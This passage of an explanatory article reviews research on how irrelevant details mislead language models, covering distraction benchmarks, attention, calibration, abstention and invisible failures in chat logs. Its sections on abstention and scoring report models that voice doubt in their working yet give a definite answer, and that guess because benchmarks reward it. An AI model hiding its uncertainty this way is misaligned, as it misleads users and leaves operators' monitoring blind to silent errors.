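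The best breakdown of the errors comes from a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which the team trained on problems without irrelevant quantities. On tests that included them, with up to 15 steps, the model found the right path in 41.3% of cases and got every step right in 35.9%. Most of its errors were therefore in choosing what to calculate, since 58.7% of its solutions took a wrong path and only 5.4% took the right path but got the arithmetic wrong. Its arithmetic seems to have been worse as well. It made a calculation error in 13% of the solutions with a correct path, compared with 2% for a model trained on problems with irrelevant quantities.

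### Whether longer problems are more vulnerable

Longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong, and Yang and colleagues report more errors in them. They model the error rate as a power law, proportional to m<sup>δ</sup>, where m is the number of irrelevant quantities. For Grok-3-Beta they give δ as about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second value is hard to reconcile with their percentages. Going from 1 irrelevant quantity to 15 should multiply the errors by 15<sup>0.49</sup>, or about 3.8, but the share of five-step solutions with an error rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. They may have fitted the curve to a different score. The general finding that more steps made matters worse is safer to rely on than the exponents.

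In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) took problems from GSM8K and filled as much as 90% of the model's input space with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles. GPT-4o solved 35 fewer problems out of 56, while o1-preview solved only two fewer. The researchers had expected the losses to depend on problem length, but they were about as large for short problems as for long ones.

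This test could easily have missed an effect of length, because each experiment had only 56 problems and very few of them were long. Its irrelevant material was also different from GSM-DC's. A news article has no connection with Claire's omelets, so adding a step to the omelet problem creates no new opportunity to use the article. In GSM-DC, the irrelevant quantities branch off from the relevant ones, so each step is another chance to use an irrelevant quantity by mistake. If this difference explains the disagreement, length matters mainly when the irrelevant detail is connected to the quantities needed for the answer.

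A user would also notice many of the failures in the second experiment, so they were not silent. With the documents, the models gave no answer about 30% of the time and often repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

### Sentences with numbers and without

The $90 tree gives a model a number it could add. To test whether the number causes the harm, Sun and colleagues added unrelated sentences to GSM8K problems, some with numbers and some without. The sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, and the rest came from a list of 20 general facts written with GPT-4's help. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each of five of the 13 models they tested. In the last two columns, the problems contain two added sentences for every original one.

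| Model | Original | One added, no number | One added, with number | Many added, no numbers | Many added, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

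Adding one irrelevant sentence without a number barely changed most models' scores, but adding one with a number lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by nearly ten points. GPT-4o and o3 lost little either way, though they lost more with numbers. Gemma 2 2B was an exception, losing eight points after one number-free sentence was added, and several small models lost ten or more when there were many such sentences.

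The experiment is causal in the sense that Sun and colleagues chose which sentence to add. But the two kinds of sentence differ in more than their numbers. A line from another word problem has a character who buys, sells or shares something, and it reads as part of an exercise, unlike a general fact about chemistry. Some of the sentences in the "with numbers" group don't contain a number. One of them, "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", was added to the middle of a problem about how far Rosie runs, just before "After that, she runs 5 miles per hour". Gemini 2.5 Flash took "she" to be Jennie, which is a fair reading of the altered text, and answered 35 miles instead of 50. A cleaner test would compare the same sentence with and without its number.

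In a further test, Sun and colleagues deleted the question from each problem and left only the facts. The models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the problems. Memorization may be part of the explanation, but many of the questions are also easy to guess. If James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week and each sprint is 60 meters, the obvious question is how far he runs in a week. When nearly every fact in a collection of problems is needed, combining all the numbers in the obvious way often gives the right answer. The same habit would lead a model to include irrelevant numbers in its calculations.

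### Irrelevant documents and conversations

In everyday use of AI assistants, irrelevant material more often comes from a document that a search returned, or an earlier part of the conversation, than from a stray sentence in the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) tested the effect of such material with NoisyBench, which draws on 11 existing datasets. These cover questions about documents, reasoning, bias and other aspects of a model's behavior, and two have the model act as a customer service agent with access to tools. The researchers ran each of 2,766 questions in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random conversation, and with a text that a language model had written to resemble the question, which they call a hard negative.

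The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ordinary means are calculated from the 11 published scores. AIME25 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MultihopRAG has questions that require facts from several documents.

| Added material | Harmonic mean | Relative fall | Ordinary mean | AIME25 | MultihopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | | 80.2 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 9.0% | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
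| Random conversation | 62.5 | 19.6% | 67.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Hard negative | 48.0 | 38.3% | 57.0 | 83.2 | 33.0 |

The widely quoted falls of 9.0%, 19.6% and 38.3% are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. They are falls in the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores, so a collapse on one or two datasets lowers it sharply. The falls in the ordinary mean are 7.5%, 16% and 29%.

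Hard negatives lowered the model's score by 51 points on MultihopRAG and by less than five on AIME25. How Lee and colleagues made these texts may explain the difference. They filtered out added material that might help the model, but a text that pointed to a wrong answer could pass that filter. A made-up passage that appears to answer a question about documents is closer to false evidence than to an irrelevant detail. The random documents and conversations don't have this problem, so they better show what irrelevant material does by itself, and they still lowered Gemini's score by several points.

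Errors can also accumulate across steps. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on those with irrelevant details. They suggest that a conclusion based on irrelevant material at one stage of a plan becomes an input to the next, as happened with the 82 notebooks.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

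Lee and colleagues then sorted their questions into five groups by how closely the added text resembled the question. As the similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. The length of the added text doesn't explain this, because longer additions didn't lead to longer replies. The researchers conclude that models reason more about material that looks relevant, and that this extra reasoning often makes the answer worse.

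The first half of this is plausible, but the evidence for the second half is only a correlation. Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the two would be correlated even if the reasoning didn't cause the errors. The groups probably also differ in other ways, since hard negatives must be concentrated among the most similar texts. In the logic test with irrelevant rules, Zheng and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and reasoning greatly reduced the loss.

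The results for images are different. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present Distract-Bench, a benchmark of 506 questions about pictures, each with a true but irrelevant item drawn into the picture. One version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five models that other teams had made by training it to reason lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The models differ in training, so this doesn't show that a given model would do better by reasoning less. But it does suggest that training a model to reason may not teach it to ignore irrelevant details.

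Distract-Bench also recorded whether replies mentioned the irrelevant item. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones, but this does not prove that the item caused the errors. GPT-5 got about 93 questions wrong with the original pictures and 111 with the altered ones, an increase of 18, while about 59 of the 111 wrong answers mention the item. Unless many other answers changed from wrong to right, GPT-5 would have got some of those 59 questions wrong anyway. A model may describe more of what is in a picture when it has difficulty interpreting it.

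### Attention

The weighting that comes before a visible mistake takes place largely in a part of the network called attention. A typical language model has a few dozen layers. In each, attention lets the calculation for one word draw on the words before it. Every earlier word i gets a score s<sub>i</sub>, and the model turns the scores into weights:

w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>

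Attention weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so an irrelevant word always has some influence. Suppose one relevant word scores 3 points higher than each irrelevant word. Its weight is then e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times the weight of each irrelevant word. It gets 20/21 of the total weight, or about 95%, when there is one irrelevant word, but only 20/40, or half, when there are 20.

In the padding experiment by Zheng and colleagues, meaningless filler hardly lowered the score. This counts against the simplest version of the attention explanation, in which irrelevant details do harm because they take up attention, whatever their meaning. The meaning of the words must affect how much attention they get or what the model does with them.

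Lee and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant statistics added. The model put far more of its attention on the irrelevant words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so the attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have gone back over the irrelevant words because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

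To tell these apart, researchers have to change the attention and see what happens to the answers. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Back to the Question*. They gave models a question about one picture along with up to five irrelevant pictures. Five irrelevant pictures lowered the average accuracy of three models by 13.3 points, while five black rectangles of the same size lowered it by only 3.2, so most of the harm again came from content rather than length.

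They then blocked particular connections in Qwen2.5-VL. Stopping the words of the prompt from drawing on the irrelevant pictures in nine of the middle layers, out of 28 in total, corrected 47% of the errors the pictures had caused. It also introduced errors in 5% of the questions that the model had answered correctly despite the pictures. Blocking the direct route from the pictures to the point where the model produces its answer corrected only 3% of the errors. The pictures seem to cause errors earlier, by altering how the model represents the question.

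The blocking experiment is the strongest evidence that attention to irrelevant material causes errors rather than just accompanying them. However, it used pictures and tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the sentence about blue notebooks works in the same way, though a researcher could try the same experiment on text.

### Habits from exercises and habits from conversation

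Attention explains how a detail gets into the calculation, but not why a model would treat a blue cover as something to subtract. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the exercises in the training data, which rarely contain unused facts. In the GSM-DC training experiment, which tests this directly, Yang and colleagues trained copies of the same small Llama model on 30,000 problems each, with different amounts of irrelevant material. On problems without irrelevant quantities, the copy trained without them got 82.0% of solutions fully right, and the copy trained on the most distracting problems got 82.3%. When the test problems included irrelevant quantities, the first fell to 35.9% and the second to 78.0%.

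The two copies were equally good at the underlying task and differed mainly in their training data, so the training data caused the gap. The gap was much smaller on problems with more steps than any in the training set, where the two copies scored 13.2% and 18.6%. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on one type of templated problem is also very different from a commercial assistant, whose training data are secret and may include plenty of problems with unused facts. The experiment shows that a lack of such problems can produce the failure, but not that it did so in GPT-4o.

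A second explanation, which also came up in the dispute over the small kiwis, is that models learn from human writing to assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, as listeners usually do. Some prompts encourage this assumption. Chatziveroglou and colleagues introduced their encyclopedia pages and financial statements as "some context you may find useful", which a cooperative reader would take as a request to use them.

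If this explanation were complete, telling the model what matters should fix the problem. Huynh and colleagues tested this with pictures. When the prompt named the relevant picture, Qwen2.5-VL recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost. When they removed the other pictures after the model had chosen the right one, accuracy returned to normal. So much of the interference remains even when the model has no reason to think the other pictures matter. For text, the closest evidence is from GSM-NoOp, where eight worked examples that ignored the irrelevant clause barely helped two small models. Neither result rules the explanation out for larger models solving written problems. A direct test would keep the problem's wording the same and vary only what the model is told about the extra sentence, for example that a teacher included it on purpose or that someone pasted it in by accident.

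The explanations are compatible. A model could learn from exercises that every number is needed to solve the problem and from conversation that every remark is relevant, then apply both assumptions through its attention mechanism.

### How people compare

People get distracted too. Yang and colleagues cite the flanker task, which the psychologists Barbara and Charles Eriksen described in 1974. A person tries to identify a target letter with other letters next to it, and responds more slowly and less accurately as distractors increase. Reasoning models behave in a loosely similar way, writing more and making more mistakes when the added text looks like the question.

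But the flanker task measures quick reactions to letters, whereas someone solving the notebook problem has time to reread it and consider whether the covers matter. We can't infer from the task how many people would subtract the eight blue notebooks, and Yang and colleagues gave their own problems only to models. A fair comparison would give people and models the same problems, with and without the detail, and record their wrong answers. If many people also answered 42, the model's mistake would look like a normal reading of a badly written question, but if nearly all of them answered 50, it would be much harder to blame the wording.

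## Whether the model registers a problem, and why it does not say so

A model that answers 42 to the notebook problem may have given 50 almost as much probability or almost none, and the user sees the same reply either way. If the two probabilities were close, the developer could use that to warn the user. Otherwise, only an outside check would reveal the error.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, following a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. On days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time, and the same should hold for every other percentage. For a model's answers, this means that

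P(right | confidence = c) = c for every value of c.

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into groups with similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub>/n) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

where n is the number of answers, n<sub>m</sub> is the number in group m, acc<sub>m</sub> is the share of that group that is right, and conf<sub>m</sub> is the group's average confidence. The table works this out for ten invented answers, six of them right.

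| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3.3 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 16 points, or 0.16. Nearly all of it comes from the 90% group, where two of the five answers were wrong.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If the model had given 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the four wrong ones. A low average can also hide poor calibration on a rare kind of question. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. It gets 882 of 980 ordinary questions right, which is 90%, but only 10 of 20 questions with an irrelevant detail. Its ECE is 0.008 over all 1,000 questions but 0.40 on the 20 altered ones.

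Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because it penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a model gives 90% to continuations that turn out right only 60% of the time, and 10% to the alternative, its average penalty is about 0.98. Giving 60% and 40% would reduce the penalty to 0.67, so training pushes the model towards the true frequencies. Later training often rewards whole replies instead, which may be why GPT-4's calibration got worse after it. Even a well-calibrated pretrained model matches the frequencies in its training text, which contains few probability problems that end with an irrelevant fact about cats, so its calibration may not hold for them.

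### Reading uncertainty from word probabilities

Researchers usually measure how widely a model spreads its probabilities with a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives 97% probability to A and 1% to each of B, C and D has an entropy of 0.24 bits and would answer A. A model that gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to A, B, C and D would also answer A, but its entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options.

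A longer reply has an entropy value for every token, and many of the high values are unrelated to the answer, so a researcher has to decide which values to count. For example, a model may be split between "so" and "therefore" while assigning 99% probability to the next number.

Lee and colleagues measured entropy, or the model's uncertainty about its next token, on NoisyBench while adding up to ten hard negatives, the texts written to resemble the question. They calculated it from the ten most likely tokens at each point in a reply, then scored the reply using its ten highest values, so the score reflects the points where the model was most uncertain. The score rose steadily as they added hard negatives.

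Part of this rise may come from the scoring method. A long reply has more tokens than a short one, so its ten highest values will tend to be higher. Lee and colleagues found that replies grew longer when the added text resembled the question, so the extra length could have raised the score even if the typical token was no less certain. They also compared replies by the number of hard negatives, not by whether the answer was right. Entropy would be useful as a warning only if it were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. If it rises equally for both, it can indicate that the input is messy but can't help users decide which answers to check.

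### Difficulty ratings that point the other way

Lee and colleagues describe their result as a fall in confidence, but they didn't ask the models how sure they were. Akimitsu (2026) came closer to asking this in *Wrong and More Confident*, which tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. In separate requests, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier.

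This difference could be chance (p = 0.071). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 points easier to 0.02 points harder, which rules out all but a trivial increase in rated difficulty, even though the models got more of these problems wrong. Akimitsu argues that a model that recognized the passage as an obstacle would have rated the problem harder. But a model could also recognize the passage as irrelevant, ignore it and give the same rating as before.

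The ratings did not predict success well even without the passage. The table divides model-problem pairs into four groups by how hard the model rated the original problem.

| Model's rating of the original | Correct without passage | Correct with passage | Points lost | Never solved without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
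| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings did not predict any difference in accuracy between the two easiest groups. Adding the passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy, where a user would be least likely to expect an error. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem can't score lower when a passage is added. Such pairs of model and problem were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu excluded pairs in which the model had solved the problem less than half the time, the link between rated difficulty and the drop in accuracy halved and was no longer statistically significant.

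A third way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question several times. Akimitsu ran every version five times and reports that irrelevant passages made reasoning models change their answers between runs, while models without a reasoning mode repeated one wrong answer. Both effects are small. The passage added about one change of answer per 13 sets of five runs for models that reason by default, and removed about one per 12 sets for models with no reasoning mode. The runs used temperature zero, which makes a model choose the likeliest token each time. A model split 55 to 45 between two answers would usually give the likelier one every time under this setting, so stable answers are weak evidence of low uncertainty.

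Rising entropy and slightly lower difficulty ratings may not conflict, because they measure different things. Entropy describes the model's probabilities while it writes an answer, and a difficulty rating is a forecast made before it starts. People can also expect a problem to be easy and then hesitate halfway through it. The tasks differed too. NoisyBench added up to ten texts that resembled the question, while the economics problems had a single passage with a median length of 37 words. Determining whether the findings conflict would require taking both measurements on the same questions.

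If a model's probabilities usually spread out when an irrelevant detail misleads it, developers could show this uncertainty to the user or train the model to express it. If they don't, asking the model how sure it is will help little, and developers must find another way to warn the user, such as having the model solve the question again or comparing its answer with the one it gives when the detail is removed.

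### Doubt in the working and certainty in the answer

Tests with unanswerable questions provide some evidence that models can generate a warning and then leave it out of their answer. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or leave out a fact. In several math and science datasets, they made questions unanswerable by deleting all the text before the final question. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

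None of the 20 models tested did well on every dataset. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. Size made little difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's output, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even on math and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The models often made up the missing facts and solved the problem with them. When s1.1 was allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it got more of the answerable questions right but abstained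 no more often on one math dataset and less often on another.

Kirichenko and colleagues normally judged only a model's final answer. When they included the working, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave a definite answer. Many assistants hide or condense the working, so their users might never see the doubt. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain openly.

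Showing users all the working would not solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, a larger share of abstentions were on questions the model should have answered. This was worst for models such as s1.1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and recheck its steps, so its working also contains doubts about correct answers.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both older than mid-2025, and neither reasoning model was a leading commercial product. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects on abstention. The models also had to stop reasoning after about 4,000 tokens, so some may have answered before resolving a doubt. The test questions called for abstention, whereas a question with an irrelevant detail calls for an answer. Even so, a model could do something similar with an irrelevant detail,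 writing "it's unclear whether the blue notebooks matter" in its working and then replying with only "42".

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behavior to the way researchers score models. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

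A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and let abstaining still score 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. If a calibrated model gave 55% to 7/32 and 45% to 7/128 on the coin question, it would do best to answer 7/32 under the first scoring rule and to abstain under the second.

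Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, similarly tells students that wrong answers lose marks. Without a stated penalty, the question doesn't indicate whether a model should guess when uncertain. A model suited to a quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses will answer too often when errors have serious consequences.

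In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument on four models from 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

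| Model | Right, normal | Wrong, normal | Right, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it would have lowered Gemini's score by ten points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. A developer who cared mainly about the ranking would leave the comparison out.

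The models also did better when the prompt stated the scoring rule, even without the comparison. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. This suggests that the models had some usable information about which answers were doubtful but did not act on it under the ordinary prompt. The information was far from perfect, since all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had made clear that answering with less than a 75% chance of being right would lower the expected score.

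### Objections to the scoring argument

Accuracy scoring explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it leaves out a warning. On a math benchmark that checks only the final number, "7/128, but please check how I counted the outcomes" earns the same point as "7/128". One possible explanation for the missing warning is that human raters prefer confident replies to hedged ones.

A penalty also can't help a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability. If a model gives 42 a 95% chance of being right on the notebook problem, it should answer under every threshold up to 0.95. The economics ratings suggest that errors from irrelevant details may often be of this kind. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training with penalties would punish misplaced confidence as well as guessing, and so might make the probabilities more accurate. Their experiment changed only the prompt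 and the use of a second answer, so it didn't test this.

It is also unclear how much benchmark scores influence what developers release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer will sometimes give up a little accuracy for fewer errors.

The evidence about rewards during training is better. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and from people's preferences between replies. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The argument predicts this decline, because rewarding only verifiably correct answers is close to scoring 1 for right and 0 for everything else. But for questions with missing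 facts, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, before any such reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies included too few questions of this kind. If so, part of the problem is a gap in the training data, which a new scoring rule would not fix.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so a model that abstains well when given a confidence threshold may still guess badly without one. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are often the most useful.

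### Developers' written standards

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both companies ask the models to be open about uncertainty. In its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer, so a silent wrong answer ranks last. OpenAI also advises models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

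Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague, and the same ranking can justify either a model that almost never hedges or one that hedges much of the time. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model with a probability p of being right then scores an average of 4p points for a confident answer, 2p + 1 for a hedged one and 2 for no answer. It should answer confidently when p is above 50% and abstain when p is below 50%, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong answer is instead worth −8 points, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but hedging becomes the best choice whenever p is between 50% and 90%.

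In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it is unsure and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, but to avoid needless caveats. These instructions can conflict when a question contains an irrelevant detail, because a remark about the detail might be welcome information or a needless caveat, depending on why the detail is there.

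The documents describe what the companies want, but on SimpleQA two of their 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered too often even when the prompt spelled out the consequences of an error.

### When a remark on an odd detail helps

A remark is most useful when another reasonable reading of the detail would change the answer. In the kiwi problem, answering "190, counting the five small ones" adds five words and lets the user correct a misunderstanding. A remark also helps when the detail suggests a mistake in the question. If a sentence about shampoo appears in a question about a loan, the user may have pasted in the wrong text and left out something that matters.

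The cat fact, by contrast, cannot change the probability, and a user who added it as a joke doesn't need to hear that it is irrelevant. Pointing out one irrelevant detail does little harm, but a question about a 40-page document may come with hundreds of irrelevant sentences, and nobody would read a reply that listed them. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model could truthfully say it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday, but that no one talks that way and "I don't know" would be more helpful.

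A model can also remark on a detail and still answer wrongly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the download problem. A user could easily have taken its comment about distracting information as a sign of careful reading. Naming the facts it had left out would have been more useful, because the user could then have seen that the restart was among them.

How much doubt justifies a warning depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a two-minute check would catch any error, and an undetected error would waste an hour, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2/60, or about 3%. If the error would waste only four minutes, the chance has to be above 50%. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. An assistant often can't determine from the question how harmful an error would be.

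Warnings also become less informative as models improve. Imagine a warning system that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If an assistant gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the system flags 240 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so about three quarters of the warnings are justified. If the assistant gets 970 right, the same system flags 24 wrong answers and 97 right ones, so only about one fifth of the warnings are justified. To keep three quarters of its warnings justified at that accuracy, the system could flag no more than eight of the 970 right answers, or less than 1%.

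## Whether users and monitoring systems notice

A clerk who asks an assistant the notebook question and gets 42 will probably write 42 in the stock record, although the shelf holds 50 notebooks. Someone may find the difference at the next stock count, but by then a miscounted delivery will seem a more likely cause than the assistant. If the assistant had refused or timed out, the clerk would have worked out the answer by hand in a minute.

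The table compares four ways of failing on this question. The operator is the company that runs the assistant.

| Failure | What the user sees | What the operator's logs record | Who can act | When the mistake surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical error | An error message | A failed request with an error code | User and operator | At once |
| Refusal | "I can't answer this question." | A completed request, which a search for refusal phrases would find | The user, and the operator if it runs the search | At once |
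| Wrong, flagged | "42, but please check whether the blue notebooks count." | A completed request, which a search for hedges might find | The user, by checking | When the user checks |
| Silent wrong answer | "There are 42 notebooks left." | A completed request that looks like any other | Nobody, until someone has a reason to doubt it | Much later, or never |

According to *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), product teams generally track completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and read some individual conversations. A silent wrong answer completes normally, arrives on time and may well satisfy the user. Only reading the conversation could uncover it, and only if the reviewer also works out the right answer.

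Reply length, which logs also record, is a poor indicator of wrong answers. In the test with the cat fact, irrelevant sentences made DeepSeek R1's replies much longer far more often than they made them wrong, so an alert for long replies would mostly flag correct ones. The operator of a live service also has no reply to the same question without the irrelevant sentence, so they can't tell whether the sentence made the reply longer.

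User complaints can help repair wrong answers as well as detect them, but users won't complain about an error they don't suspect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested repairs on answers with planted errors, such as a swapped name or a missing crucial fact. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 81.7% of the errors without feedback and 90.9% when given a brief comment like one a user might write, which halved the number of errors left.

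### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof studied 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. The chats date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and the main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for instance by correcting ChatGPT or repeating the request, and in 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

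Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" when the user doesn't react to it, whatever the reply said. They would count an unflagged 42 as a visible failure if the clerk wrote back "that's wrong", even though it is a silent wrong answer. They would count a wrong answer with a clear warning as invisible if the clerk left without responding.

Their closest category to a silent wrong answer is the "confidence trap", in which the assistant presents false information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. It was one of their three most common patterns. Each of the three appeared in more conversations than purely visible failures did (7,632).

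In one published example, a user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answers Baltimore. The user asks for the number and gets 348 homicides, then asks about Chicago and gets 492. ChatGPT answers Chicago only when the user asks again which city had the most, and it doesn't mention that its first answer was different. The model that labeled this chat described the first reply as unhedged, although ChatGPT warns in the second sentence of that reply that crime statistics vary by source. The reply could reasonably be called hedged or unhedged, because the warning would fit any question about crime and gives no reason to doubt Baltimore in particular.

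The 79% figure needs qualifying because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, which leaves the same record whether the user was satisfied or misled. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is the better guide to how often people fail to react when they have shown that they are willing to write back. (An earlier version of the paper, with labels from an older Claude model, gave 78% overall and 54.7% for longer conversations.)

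The labels may also be less reliable than they look. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked from the same list of tags describing each chat, they agreed very closely on which chats contained a confidence trap (kappa 0.92). When they read the chats themselves, kappa was 0.51. The higher figure shows that the two models draw similar conclusions from the same tags, but those conclusions could still be wrong.

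The study also covers failures of every kind, including vague requests and replies that missed the point. It has no separate count for irrelevant details.

To test whether newer models would do better, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message chats. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new replies and couldn't react to them.

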